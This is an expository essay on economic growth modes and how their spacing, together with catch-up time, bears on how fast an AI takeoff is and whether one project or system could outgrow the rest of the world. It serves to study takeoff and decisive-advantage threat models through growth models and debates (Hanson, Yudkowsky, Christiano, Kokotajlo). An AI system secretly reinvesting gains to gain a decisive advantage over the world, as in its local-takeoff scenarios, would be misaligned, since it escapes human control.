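# How far apart economic growth modes lie, and what the spacing means for the speed of AI takeoff

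## Growth modes and the question of how far apart they lie

A growth mode is a period in which an economy doubles at a roughly constant pace because one way of producing dominates it. Economists who divide history this way usually count three modes: foraging, farming and industry. World output doubled about every 900 years under farming and doubles about every 15 years under industry. Some writers expect a faster mode to follow once artificial intelligence (AI) can do most human work. The number of possible modes beyond industry, and how far apart they lie, would partly determine how abrupt that change is and whether one company or machine could get far ahead of everyone else.

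### Steady growth and growth that speeds up

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, and its doubling time, T, is constant. For a yearly growth rate g, T is about ln 2 / g years, or roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. An industrial economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, while a farming economy that grows by 0.077 percent a year takes 900. If the industrial economy could keep growing at that rate for 900 years, it would double 60 times while the farming economy doubled once, and its output would increase by a factor of more than a billion billion.

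The economist Robin Hanson formalized the idea of history as a series of such modes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In his view, only a handful of the thousands of large changes in the world economy altered its overall growth rate. Some part of the economy is often growing much faster than the whole, but it nearly always slows down when the size of the rest of the economy limits it. Very rarely, a part keeps up its pace until it makes up most of the economy, and the whole economy then grows at that pace too.

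Farming is the clearer case. Hanson wrote ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, that a few of the world's four million people settled down to farm about 10,000 years ago. Foragers had doubled their numbers about once every quarter of a million years. Farmers doubled theirs about every 900 years and before long were most of humanity. Population stands in for output in these early periods because people lived close to subsistence, so an economy that could produce more mostly ended up with more people. Fire, writing, computers and plastics were also great inventions, but in Hanson's account each arrived within a mode and left its growth rate about the same.

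The simplest explanation Hanson considers for why nobody grew at the faster rate earlier is a minimum scale. A mode may be out of reach until the economy has a certain size, density or level of technology. If so, there may be ways of growing faster than industry that no economy can use yet.

Hyperbolic growth describes the same history without modes. The growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so doubling times keep shrinking. Output Y follows dY/dt = aY^(1+b), where a and b are positive constants, and each doubling takes 1/2^b as long as the one before. With b equal to 1, an economy that needs 100 years for its first doubling needs 50 for the second and 25 for the third. The infinite series of doublings takes 200 years in total, at which point output is infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so a hyperbolic curve must stop fitting before that point. The first hyperbolic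 curve fitted to world population, in 1960, reached infinity early in the twenty-first century, and Hanson recalls that work as an infamous warning against taking a model too literally.

Economists writing about AI also distinguish the two patterns. In their survey of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek list a permanent rise in the growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought, separately from an acceleration that never stops.

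### Takeoff, and who takes off

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. Writers define its start and end differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), measured it from AI at about the human level to AI vastly beyond all of humanity's combined intellect. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how states could verify limits on AI, takeoff begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

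Other definitions track economic output rather than the abilities of the machines. The two kinds of measure can give different results, because AI research might speed up inside a few laboratories well before the wider economy showed any sign of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this possibility as crucial.

Much of the vocabulary comes from a debate that Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held on a blog in late 2008, with guest posts by the researcher Carl Shulman. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange, in which "foom" is slang for a sudden burst of self-improvement. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent. In 2018, the AI safety researcher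 Paul Christiano restated the question in terms of how quickly world output doubles. He later debated it with Yudkowsky, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* discusses that debate.

In 2008 the two men disagreed about the prospect of a local takeoff, in which one project or system outgrows the rest of the world combined. Hanson illustrated the idea with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company picks a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and uses each improved version to make the next. It does not share the important gains, and it reveals itself only when its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. In terms of growth modes, a small part of the old economy enters a new mode first and displaces everyone else before they can join.

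The alternative is a takeoff in which the whole economy speeds up together. Somebody still enters the new growth mode first, but suppliers, customers and imitators follow soon enough that the leader never grows larger than all of them combined.

Neither kind of takeoff has a fixed speed. An economy that speeds up as a whole could still double every few months, and Hanson expected AI to produce growth like that. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying that he had never disputed that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's, and that the issue for him was how fast one AI system would grow relative to the rest of the world. Yudkowsky wrote that a local takeoff lasting two years would support his argument just as well as one lasting a week.

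### Gaps in the list

The possible ways for an economy to grow, or growth modes, can be ranked by the speed they allow. Foraging is near the bottom, farming is some way above it, and industry is above that. There may be wide gaps between modes, so that an industrial economy has to find a rare and very large innovation before it can grow much faster. Or the modes may be so close together that there is always one slightly faster than the current one.

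Economists rank investments in much the same way. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson ranks all the projects that technology makes possible, from the best return to the worst. Growth modes are harder to rank because the historical record includes only those that some economy has entered. Three modes give two gaps, both very large, but they are weak evidence about the gaps higher up the list, which no economy has reached.

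The distance between growth modes matters most for the extreme version of a local takeoff. Hanson mentions that a few people think a single machine might work through a whole series of potent innovations by itself, unnoticed, within a week. He thought this unlikely, but in the 2008 debate he allowed that the world might reach even faster modes within a few years of entering a new one. Whether one system could pass through several modes before the rest of the world has entered the first depends on three quantities, and people who talk about "a big jump" may mean any of them.

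One measure of the distance between growth modes is step height, h, which is how many times faster a mode grows than the mode before it. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson puts the step from foraging to farming at about 250 and the step from farming to industry at about 60.

Another is step width, w, the number of doublings that must happen within a mode before the next one can be reached. The same article counts nine doublings of the economy under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. These counts only loosely measure how many doublings were necessary. Farming economies, for example, might have been ready for industry after five doublings but not reached it for centuries. Seven doublings take 6,300 years at the pace of farming, 105 years at the pace of industry, and seven months in an economy that doubles monthly, so a step of constant width takes less time in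 each faster mode.

Catch-up time, L, is the number of years between a leader's entry into a new growth mode and the rest of the world's. It depends on factors such as secrecy, trade and how easily others can copy a method, and it can't be inferred from a ranking of modes by speed. However, a given lead matters more in a faster mode. A one-year lead is a fifteenth of a doubling in today's economy. In an economy that doubles every month, it is twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000.

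Height and width are easy to confuse because both affect how much growth accelerates over the long run. Suppose an economy doubles every 15 years and will grow 64 times faster once its output has risen 64-fold. If it gets there in one step, with h = 64 and w = 6, it doubles six times at the old pace, which takes 90 years, and then switches abruptly to doubling every twelve weeks. If it takes six small steps, with h = 2 and w = 1, its doublings last 15 years, 7.5 years, 3.75 years and so on, and it reaches the same size and speed after about 30 years, speeding up after each doubling.

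The second path comes close to a near-continuum of modes, with steps so low and narrow that growth speeds up almost smoothly. If the steps shrink further in the same proportion, the path turns into hyperbolic growth, with b equal to the base-2 logarithm of h, divided by w. In this example, b is 1 for both the single high step and the six low ones. Hanson's rough figures for foraging and farming give similar values of about 0.89 and 0.84. The average acceleration over human history is therefore not enough to determine the spacing of modes, since a few high, wide steps can produce the same average as a great many small ones.

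### What "continuous" leaves open

Many people who doubt a sudden takeoff say they expect a continuous one, but the word is used in competing ways. Matthew Barnett, who compiled these usages in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, defines a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as past progress would have led people to expect. His definition inverts the researcher Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuity as an advance far above the earlier trend. She measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of ordinary progress it achieves at once.

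Growth can be continuous in this sense and still be nearly vertical on a graph. Hyperbolic growth, for example, has no jumps but reaches infinity by a fixed date. Christiano's "slow takeoff" would also be fast. It requires only that world output double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rightly calls extremely rapid by historical standards.

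Hanson's modes raise a deeper problem, which Barnett's catalogue spells out: whether a change counts as a discontinuity depends on which stretch of the past a forecaster extends, and the definition above does not specify one. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's trend would have been badly wrong, and the Industrial Revolution would count as a discontinuity. But a forecaster who looked back over two million years, and knew that farming had once multiplied the growth rate by 250, might have regarded another great speed-up as normal. The same problem applies to AI. Another speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut the world economy's doubling time to between three weeks and three months, which would break sharply from the twentieth-century trend but fit the longer sequence of modes.

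How sudden a transition looks also depends on whether its length is measured in years or relative to the rate of growth. According to Hanson's article, each past transition between growth modes took much less time than the economy needed to double under the old mode. The transition to farming took a few millennia, and the transition to industry took a few centuries. Both were sudden by that standard, although hardly anyone who lived through them would have noticed a jump. The writer Tobias Baumann has suggested measuring takeoff in "economic time", which adjusts calendar time for the rate of growth. A transition out of industry could take up to about a decade and still be sudden in this relative sense.

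Finally, a takeoff can be both continuous and local. In the main table of *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, the entry for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has no discontinuity in AI development, but a single project still gains a decisive advantage. On a steep enough curve, a project only a few months ahead may be many doublings ahead without ever departing from the trend.

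## What the spread of investment returns implies for growth

Nobody can observe growth modes faster than industry, but economists have models of something similar, the returns on all the projects an economy could invest in. In 1998, Hanson worked out what the spread of those returns means for a whole economy, and other economists have tried to explain what makes good ideas common or rare.

### Supply and demand for capital

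Hanson uses "capital" to mean anything that helps make what people want, from machines to a musician's skills. An economy can use capital to make products or more capital. Hanson ranks investment projects by their return. An economy that invests more has to go further down the list and accept projects with lower returns. The last project it accepts is called the marginal project.

The model uses these quantities:

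- s, the share of income that the economy invests
- A, the yearly return on the marginal project after depreciation, including gains that go to people other than the investor
- i, the "internality", or the share of that return that the investor receives
- r, the market rate of return, which is what investors actually earn
- g, the growth rate of consumption per person
- n, the growth rate of population
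- p, the rate at which people discount the future
- a, risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer

Four equations connect them. Demand for capital is A = A(s), a curve that slopes down because each extra project is worse than the one before. Supply of capital is r = p + ag. Investors ask for a higher return when growth is fast, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. The third equation, r = iA, splits the return between the investor and everyone else. The fourth, g + n = sA, is an accounting identity in which total consumption grows by the share invested times the return on it.

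To find where supply meets demand, take g = sA − n from the fourth equation and put it into the second, which gives r = p + a(sA − n). Since r is also iA, it follows that iA − asA = p − an, and therefore

A = (p − an) / (i − as).

This is the return the marginal project must offer for people to invest a share s of their income. Growth per person is then g = sA − n, or (sp − in)/(i − as). The essay instead gives s(p − n)/(i − as), which equals total consumption growth, g + n, when a = 1.

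For 1995, Hanson used p = 3 percent, n = 1.4 percent, a = 1, i = 0.5 and s = 0.34. The numerator is 1.6 percent and the denominator 0.16, so the marginal project returns 10 percent a year. Investors keep half of that, and consumption per person grows by 2 percent. Raising s while holding the other values fixed gives the lower rows of this table.

| Share invested (s) | Return on the marginal project (A) | Return to investors (r) | Growth per person (g) | Doubling time of total consumption |
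|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 20 years |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% | 4.8 years |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% | 11 months |

Investment rises by less than half between the first row and the last, while the return on the marginal project rises sixteenfold, because better projects have two opposite effects on saving. When A rises by one point, investors earn i points more, which here is 0.5. But the faster growth also raises the return they require by a × s points, which is 0.34 in 1995. Their earnings rise by more than the return they require, so they save more. As s approaches i/a, here 0.5, the two effects nearly cancel, and even a small increase in saving requires an enormous rise in A.

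The supply curve is therefore almost flat over a long range and then almost vertical. Hanson calls the two parts a slow mode and a fast mode of the economy. Unlike foraging, farming and industry, these modes both lie on one smooth curve, and an economy can move from one to the other without any single great invention. His historical figures fit the flat part. Between 1750 and 1995, s rose from 7 to 34 percent, while A rose only from 6 to 10 percent.

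Hanson inferred those savings figures from growth rates, using the same equations, so they are weaker evidence than measurements would be. He then extended the trend and found that s/i would reach 100 percent around 2150, when growth could become explosive. In a comment on the essay, Bostrom pointed out that the trend had only three usable data points, because Hanson had called the one for 1750 very crude. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was problematic and said he had started fitting long-run output with a sum of exponentials instead.

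The value of i is also a guess. If investors captured 80 percent of the return rather than 50, the same growth figures for 1995 would imply that the world invested 54 percent of its income at about 6 percent, and the steep part of the curve would begin near s = 0.8. If i were larger than a, the economy could never reach the steep part, because it would have to invest more than its entire income. With a = 1, explosive growth therefore requires investments to benefit outsiders on balance. It also requires p to be larger than the product an, so population growth has to stay below 3 percent a year.

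### Why a few brilliant projects do not speed up the economy

Setting the two expressions for r equal gives g = (iA − p)/a. With preferences and i held fixed, growth per person depends only on the return on the marginal project. Raising that return from 10 to 12 percent raises growth from 2 to 3 percent. If the marginal return stays at 10 percent, growth stays at 2 percent even when the returns on the best tenth of projects are multiplied by ten.

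Hanson argues that an economy with some spectacular investments need not grow faster than one without them, because investors race one another for those investments and use up the excess return. Suppose a project would pay 5 percent if someone began it today and 20 percent if everyone waited ten years for better technology and a larger market. Only the first team to try it will earn much, so at a market rate of 5 percent, somebody begins today and nobody earns the 20 percent.

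One of Hanson's examples is Microsoft, whose control of PC operating systems let it make many attractive investments that no rival could. But companies had earlier competed in an open race to supply the dominant operating system, and they tried harder because they could foresee the prize. A competitive return was enough for them to enter that race.

Barzel made a related argument in a 1968 essay on the timing of innovations. Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, summarizes it by comparing technological information to a fishery. If the catch goes to whoever arrives first, people fish too early and too much, whereas an exclusive owner would wait. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes evidence that patent races are common and affect how firms innovate. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed for a telephone patent on the same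 day. This evidence supports Hanson's mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of the excess return the racers use up, and the equations assume they use up all of it.

A technology can avoid this problem if it is useful in so many places that it greatly improves even the worst project anyone undertakes. The number of good projects therefore matters more than the quality of the best one. The height of the demand curve matters little compared with its width, at least while the economy is on the flat part of the supply curve.

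Bottlenecks limit the gains from even a broadly useful input, however. Most production needs many inputs at once, including land, energy, skilled workers, distribution and regulatory approval. Making one of them far cheaper helps only until the others hold production back. Hanson noted that free electricity would make little difference to consumers in the short term, because they pay mostly for its transport. Computers were quickly getting cheaper in 1998, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and a particular business was not falling as quickly.

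The same argument is central to current work on AI and growth, where economists often call bottlenecks "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into tasks and find that machines' productivity at the tasks they perform has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. But the tasks people still do limit total output, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

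How soon that might happen is disputed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes results from Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the critique *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, but expects automation to come earlier and therefore growth to be at least 30 percent by then.

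With his 1995 values, Hanson's equations imply that total growth of 13 percent requires a marginal project that returns 29 percent a year, and growth of 30 percent requires one that returns 63 percent. The marginal project is the least attractive investment that anybody in the world still thinks worth making. An AI system that earned 63 percent in software and drug design would therefore not be enough for 30 percent growth if the next warehouse or nursing school still returned 10 percent.

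### An investor that keeps its gains to itself

Hanson's model averages over many competing investors, which limits what it can contribute to the debate about local takeoff. It treats all capital as the same. It also assumes that nobody owns investment opportunities long-term, so average returns equal the market rate. Risk enters only through *a*, although Bostrom suggested that people may have saved more since 1750 partly because plague and confiscation had become less likely. Hanson accepted this as a real omission.

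The most important omission is a single actor that finances itself and shares nothing. It does not need to attract savers, so r = p + ag does not limit it. It can reinvest everything it makes, and its own i is close to 1 because nobody else benefits, so it grows at the rate of return on its own projects. If that return were 100 percent a year while the rest of the world grew at 3.4 percent, an actor that started with a thousandth of the world's output would overtake everyone else combined in under eleven years. Meanwhile, the return on the marginal project in the wider economy could stay as low as before.

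Bostrom raised this possibility too, saying that there might not be many competing agents after a singularity. Hanson replied that he was fairly confident there would be, because he doubted that early breakthroughs in superintelligence or nanotechnology would quickly lead to more advanced ones.

The actor in the example can keep doubling only if others fail to copy it and it still finds projects that pay 100 percent when it is a thousand times larger. If very good projects are scarce, it soon runs out of them and has to accept ordinary ones. It would also face every bottleneck the world faces, unless it traded with outsiders and so shared some of its gains with them. We can't tell from the equations whether good projects are scarce, because the list of projects is an input to A(s). Hanson notes that the curve can move either way over time. Better technology raises the return on projects that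 nobody has started, but people do the best ones first, and the number of attractive projects may not keep up with the size of the economy.

### Ideas as draws from a distribution

One way to explain the list is to treat research as a search. In Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), the forerunner of his article *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), researchers draw new techniques at random from a fixed distribution of quality. A technique is worth patenting only if it is better than the best one in use. As the best one improves, researchers need more draws to beat it.

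Kortum wanted to explain why the number of American research scientists and engineers had grown greatly while the number of patents stayed roughly flat and productivity rose steadily. If a constant number of patents produces constant percentage growth, each patent must on average raise productivity by a constant percentage. He showed that this requires the quality of ideas to follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea is better than x is x^(−β). This distribution has a thick tail, so extremely good ideas are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A higher β makes the tail thinner.

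Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, generalized the result. After K draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw sets a new record is about 1/K. For example, if daily temperatures are independent, each of K days has a 1/K chance of being the hottest. The shape of the distribution therefore affects how large records are but not how often they are set.

The next table shows this for three distributions. The "typical best" is the value that one more draw has a 1/K chance of beating, and the "average gain" is the average amount by which a new record exceeds that value.

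| Distribution of ideas | Typical best of 1,000 | Average gain from the next record | Typical best of 1,000,000 | Average gain from the next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 3.1 | 9% | 4.8 | 4% |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 6.9 | 14% | 13.8 | 7% |
| Pareto (β = 2) | 32 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |

With a thin tail, as in the normal and exponential cases, the best ideas become closer in quality as search goes on, so the next improvement will be small. With the thick tail of this Pareto case, a new record doubles the old best on average, however far the search has gone.

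With thin tails, productivity can keep growing at a constant percentage rate only if the number of draws grows faster than exponentially. If the number of draws from an exponential distribution grows exponentially, the best draw rises only linearly. Jones solves this problem by treating ideas as recipes. N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out. If researchers evaluate the recipes from a number of ingredients that grows exponentially, the number of draws grows fast enough to offset the thin tail exactly, and productivity grows at a constant percentage rate.

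Kortum's model implies that the number of patents granted each year should stay constant, while Jones's implies that it should grow exponentially because each patent is a smaller step. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, the pattern Kortum set out to explain. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that if each patent were still a constant percentage improvement, economic growth should have become eight times faster, which it has not.

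Legal changes made patents easier to obtain after 1980, so the raw count may exaggerate the rise. But between 1950 and 1990, before most of that rise, patenting fell in only eight of the 129 technology classes Jones examined. A count of "breakthrough" patents, which machine learning identified as both novel and influential, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. That count was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, though, so it does not follow Jones's model closely either.

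On balance, this favors thin tails, and so a dense supply of small improvements. But if ideas crowd together near the frontier, the gap between the best and second-best producers should keep shrinking, and so should profit margins. Jones acknowledges that they have not, and says the model needs some other explanation for lasting differences between firms.

Patents are also limited evidence about growth modes. They record only the ideas that people have already found, and a tail can look thin over the range that researchers have explored but be thicker further out. A small difference in the tail can greatly change growth. In Jones's model of combinatorial search, growth is steady if the value of recipes follows a normal distribution, but the growth rate itself increases exponentially if the value is lognormal.

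### Smooth processes that look like jumps

With recipes, new ideas can also become ingredients for later ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modeled this feedback and compared it to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get new varieties. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a numerical example in which 1 percent of pairs of ideas are useful. An initial 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, and testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61.

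Growth slows from 49 percent in the first round to 41 percent in the second. The same rule then produces about 1.6 million pairs to test by the sixth round and 153 million by the seventh, so a forecaster who saw only the first two rounds might wrongly predict stagnation.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, apply the same logic to the Industrial Revolution. If M is the number of distinct goods in the economy, then in each period

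M(t+1) − M(t) = P × [α₁M + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + α₄C(M,4)],

where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k goods out of M. P sets the overall chance of success, and the α terms get smaller because a combination of four things is less likely to work than a modification of one. An airplane, for example, combines a glider and an internal combustion engine. In their simulation of the years since AD 1, P is about 0.0006 and M begins at 50 or 88.

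The number of goods grows slowly for most of the simulation and then rises sharply. The authors think that people have been tinkering in this way since before modern humans appeared, and that takeoff was certain to happen somewhere eventually. They see its happening in England around 1800 as largely an accident, which doesn't need to be explained by Protestantism, the Glorious Revolution or English inheritance customs.

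The model is close to hyperbolic growth. Even with 50 goods, the paper's parameter values imply that combinations of four goods account for about 85 percent of new goods, and the number of such combinations rises roughly with the fourth power of M. In the notation for hyperbolic growth, b is about 3, so each doubling of the number of goods takes around an eighth as long as the one before. The model has no steps, so a near-continuum of small improvements can produce a history that looks, from a distance, like a long flat mode followed by a leap.

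This does not show that history happened that way. Koppl and colleagues chose their parameters to fit world output since AD 1 and took population from historical estimates instead of deriving it, so the good fit is not much of a test. A later mathematical study of the model, *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), points out that an ordinary process would give the same hockey-stick shape if its rate of innovation had been low and constant and then risen over one or two centuries. That would in effect be a step between two modes, and we can't distinguish the two explanations by the shape of the curve alone.

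The unlimited version is also hard to reconcile with the steady growth of output per person in rich countries over the past hundred years. Weitzman's explanation is that the economy's capacity to test ideas comes to limit growth. If testing a pair costs a million dollars, a country with the 2020 output of the United States could test at most 21 million pairs a year. That is enough to test every pair up to the sixth round of the example, but only a small fraction of those in the seventh. From then on, growth depends on how much the economy can spend on research, and it settles to a steady exponential rate. One unchanging rule therefore produces slow growth, then an explosion, then something very like a new growth mode.

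Jones avoids this limit by assuming that researchers can dismiss bad recipes with almost no effort, much as a chess grandmaster ignores most legal moves. If each recipe took effort to examine, growth in his model would slow.

Measurements of recombination itself are rare. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke down anti-allergic drugs into their chemical building blocks and found that 79 percent of the new drugs between 1990 and 2010 rearranged known blocks, while 13 percent introduced a new one. Drugs with a new block were worth more to investors and drew more citations from later patents. In Teng's calibrated model, growth falls to zero in the long run without recombination. These findings cover only one class of drugs, but they fit a world with many modest projects and a few valuable ones that open up further combinations. They also suggest that working alone would be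 a disadvantage, since 44 percent of the new drugs borrowed a block that was new to the firm and that another company had pioneered, while 35 percent relied only on blocks the firm had used before.

If growth is steady today because the capacity to test ideas is limited, greatly expanding that capacity could start another acceleration, and AI is the obvious candidate. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* presents this as possible but predicts that the acceleration would be temporary. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses. No machine could search all of those combinations, so the acceleration would last only as long as AI could keep picking out the promising ones.

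## How step size and catch-up time decide how far one system can climb

A small model can illustrate how step height, step width and catch-up time together determine how far a leader gets before others follow. Its round numbers do not describe any real economy.

### A staircase of growth modes

Suppose one system enters a new mode in which its output doubles every T years, and after every w doublings it moves to a mode that is h times faster. For now, assume that its own growth is enough to reach each mode, that there is no fastest mode, and that everyone else stays in the old economy until the catch-up time, L, has passed.

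The system spends wT years in the first new mode, wT/h in the second and wT/h² in the third. These times form a geometric series, and the whole climb takes

wT / (1 − 1/h).

An endless series of steps therefore takes a finite time, and most of that time goes to the first step unless the steps are very small. With h = 100, the first step takes 99 percent of the total time.

To compare wide and narrow spacing fairly, the table holds the average acceleration fixed. It sets b, or log₂(h)/w, to 0.83, close to the historical value for farming. A hundredfold step then requires eight doublings, a tenfold step requires four, and a 3.16-fold step (the square root of ten) requires two. As the steps shrink and h approaches 1, the climb time approaches T/(b ln 2).

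| Step height (h) | Step width (w) | Time to climb every mode | Leader's growth if L = T | Leader's growth if L = 3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8.1T | 2-fold | 8-fold, still in the first new mode |
| 10 | 4 | 4.4T | 2-fold | 8-fold, still in the first new mode |
| 3.16 | 2 | 2.9T | 2-fold | has passed every mode |
| Smooth limit | – | 1.7T | 2.8-fold | has passed every mode |

If others catch up after 3T, a leader on wide steps has grown eightfold and is still in its first new mode, while a leader on a near-continuum has passed through every new mode. If T is one year, the full climb takes about eight years on the widest steps and less than two on the near-continuum.

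The width of the steps causes this difference. A leader on wide steps must double eight times at the slowest of the new speeds before it can speed up, whereas narrow steps let it speed up almost at once. Making the steps higher without widening them shortens the climb. With the width w fixed at 2, raising the height h from 3.16 to 100 cuts the climb from 2.9T to 2.0T. Wide spacing slows the leader only because, at a given average acceleration, higher steps are also wider.

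A near-continuum of growth modes gives a leader little advantage if others soon copy it. After one doubling time, the smooth path has multiplied its output by 2.8 instead of 2. The difference becomes large only if the lead lasts about 1.7 doubling times or longer.

### Why smooth progress can favor one system

This result contradicts the common intuition that jumps lead to a fast, local takeoff while smooth progress keeps everyone close together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) summarizes the intuition before arguing against it: if growth is continuous and spreads through trade and theft, some rival is always only slightly behind the leader, and coalitions can make up the difference.

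The argument relies on a small gap in time being a small gap in power, which is true only when growth is slow. Growth can be continuous and still very steep, like the face of Mount Everest, the example used in the essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, most directly links spacing to local takeoff. Under exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the United States starts with eight times Britain's output, it still has eight times as much a century later. Under superexponential growth, such as hyperbolic growth, the larger country always grows faster and its share approaches 100 percent.

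Forethought's two cases correspond to the inside of a single wide mode and to a near-continuum of modes, although Forethought does not itself divide growth into modes. Once a leader and a follower have both entered a wide mode, they grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. On a near-continuum, the leader is always in a slightly faster mode than the follower. If both follow the same curve independently, the follower stays the same number of months behind while the ratio between them keeps growing.

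But growth could also accelerate smoothly without a local takeoff. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, reports that Christiano expects roughly hyperbolic growth, no discontinuity, and many systems of comparable power. These views are consistent if followers stay within a fraction of a doubling time of the leader, or if they share most of their progress with it. Someone who accepts a near-continuum can therefore reject a local takeoff, but must explain why leads will be short.

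### What one high step gives the first to reach it

The common intuition is right that whoever first crosses a wide gap is in a much faster-growing economy than everyone else until somebody follows. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* accordingly says that a discontinuity around human-level AI would make it very likely that a single project leads at first.

Large jumps can also make the lead longer. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest. One was "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, so luck doesn't average out.

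For example, suppose two equally able teams each need 100 months on average to reach a new mode, and neither can copy the other. If they need one big discovery that is equally likely to come in any month, the first team to succeed will lead by 100 months on average. If they need 100 small discoveries that each take a month on average, the expected lead is only about 11 months. So a near-continuum may shorten the lead by more than it shortens the climb. The table above doesn't account for this because it gives every leader the same L.

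The table also uses the same T in every row, so it covers only what lies above a first new mode whose speed is already known. If the gap between industry and that mode follows the same pattern as all the later gaps, then T is today's doubling time divided by h, and a larger step also makes the first new mode faster. For an industrial economy that doubles every 15 years, this reverses the order of the results.

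| Step height (h) | Step width (w) | Doubling time of the first new mode | Time to climb every mode | Leader's growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8 weeks | 1.2 years | has passed every mode |
| 10 | 4 | 18 months | 6.7 years | 2-fold |
| 3.16 | 2 | 4.7 years | 14 years | 25% |
| Smooth limit | – | 15 years | 26 years | 7% |

Eighteen months is a tenth of the old doubling time. When h = 100, it is also 10T, which is long enough to climb even the widest steps. On the smooth path, a leader grows hardly more in that time than an ordinary industrial economy does.

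People who call growth modes "discrete" may mean either of two things, which have opposite implications. If the first gap beyond industry is large, the first system to cross it gains a lot from each month of its lead. If the later gaps are also large, that system needs many doublings before it can grow any faster. A large first gap followed by very small ones would favor a local takeoff most. A system that doubled every eight weeks and could then speed up smoothly would finish the climb in about three months.

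### Whether followers keep the old pace or the new one

The two tables lead to different conclusions mainly because they measure the lead differently. Catch-up may speed up with the new mode, so that followers join it after a fixed number of the leader's doublings. Or it may proceed at the old mode's pace and take a fixed number of years, however fast the leader grows.

Hanson considered the first possibility in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), where he supposed that a first mover's advantage might last for a fixed multiple of the doubling time. He expected the economy to double every week to month in the next growth mode. If the multiple were three, the lead would last between three weeks and three months, and the leader would grow eightfold. A lead that stayed at 18 months despite the faster growth would instead allow 18 monthly doublings, or growth by a factor of about 260,000. Hanson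 expected only moderate inequality, partly because he thought each past transition had favored its pioneers less than the one before.

Before he changed his mind on this question, Kokotajlo argued that a technological lead of about 30 years was enough for one power to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and he thought a project had a reasonable chance of keeping one for a few years.

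In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explains that he had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage".) If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but the car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead.

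If only 10 percent of the leading project's new ideas come from its own work, the rest come from public discoveries that help its rival equally. The leader then pulls slightly further ahead in progress, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

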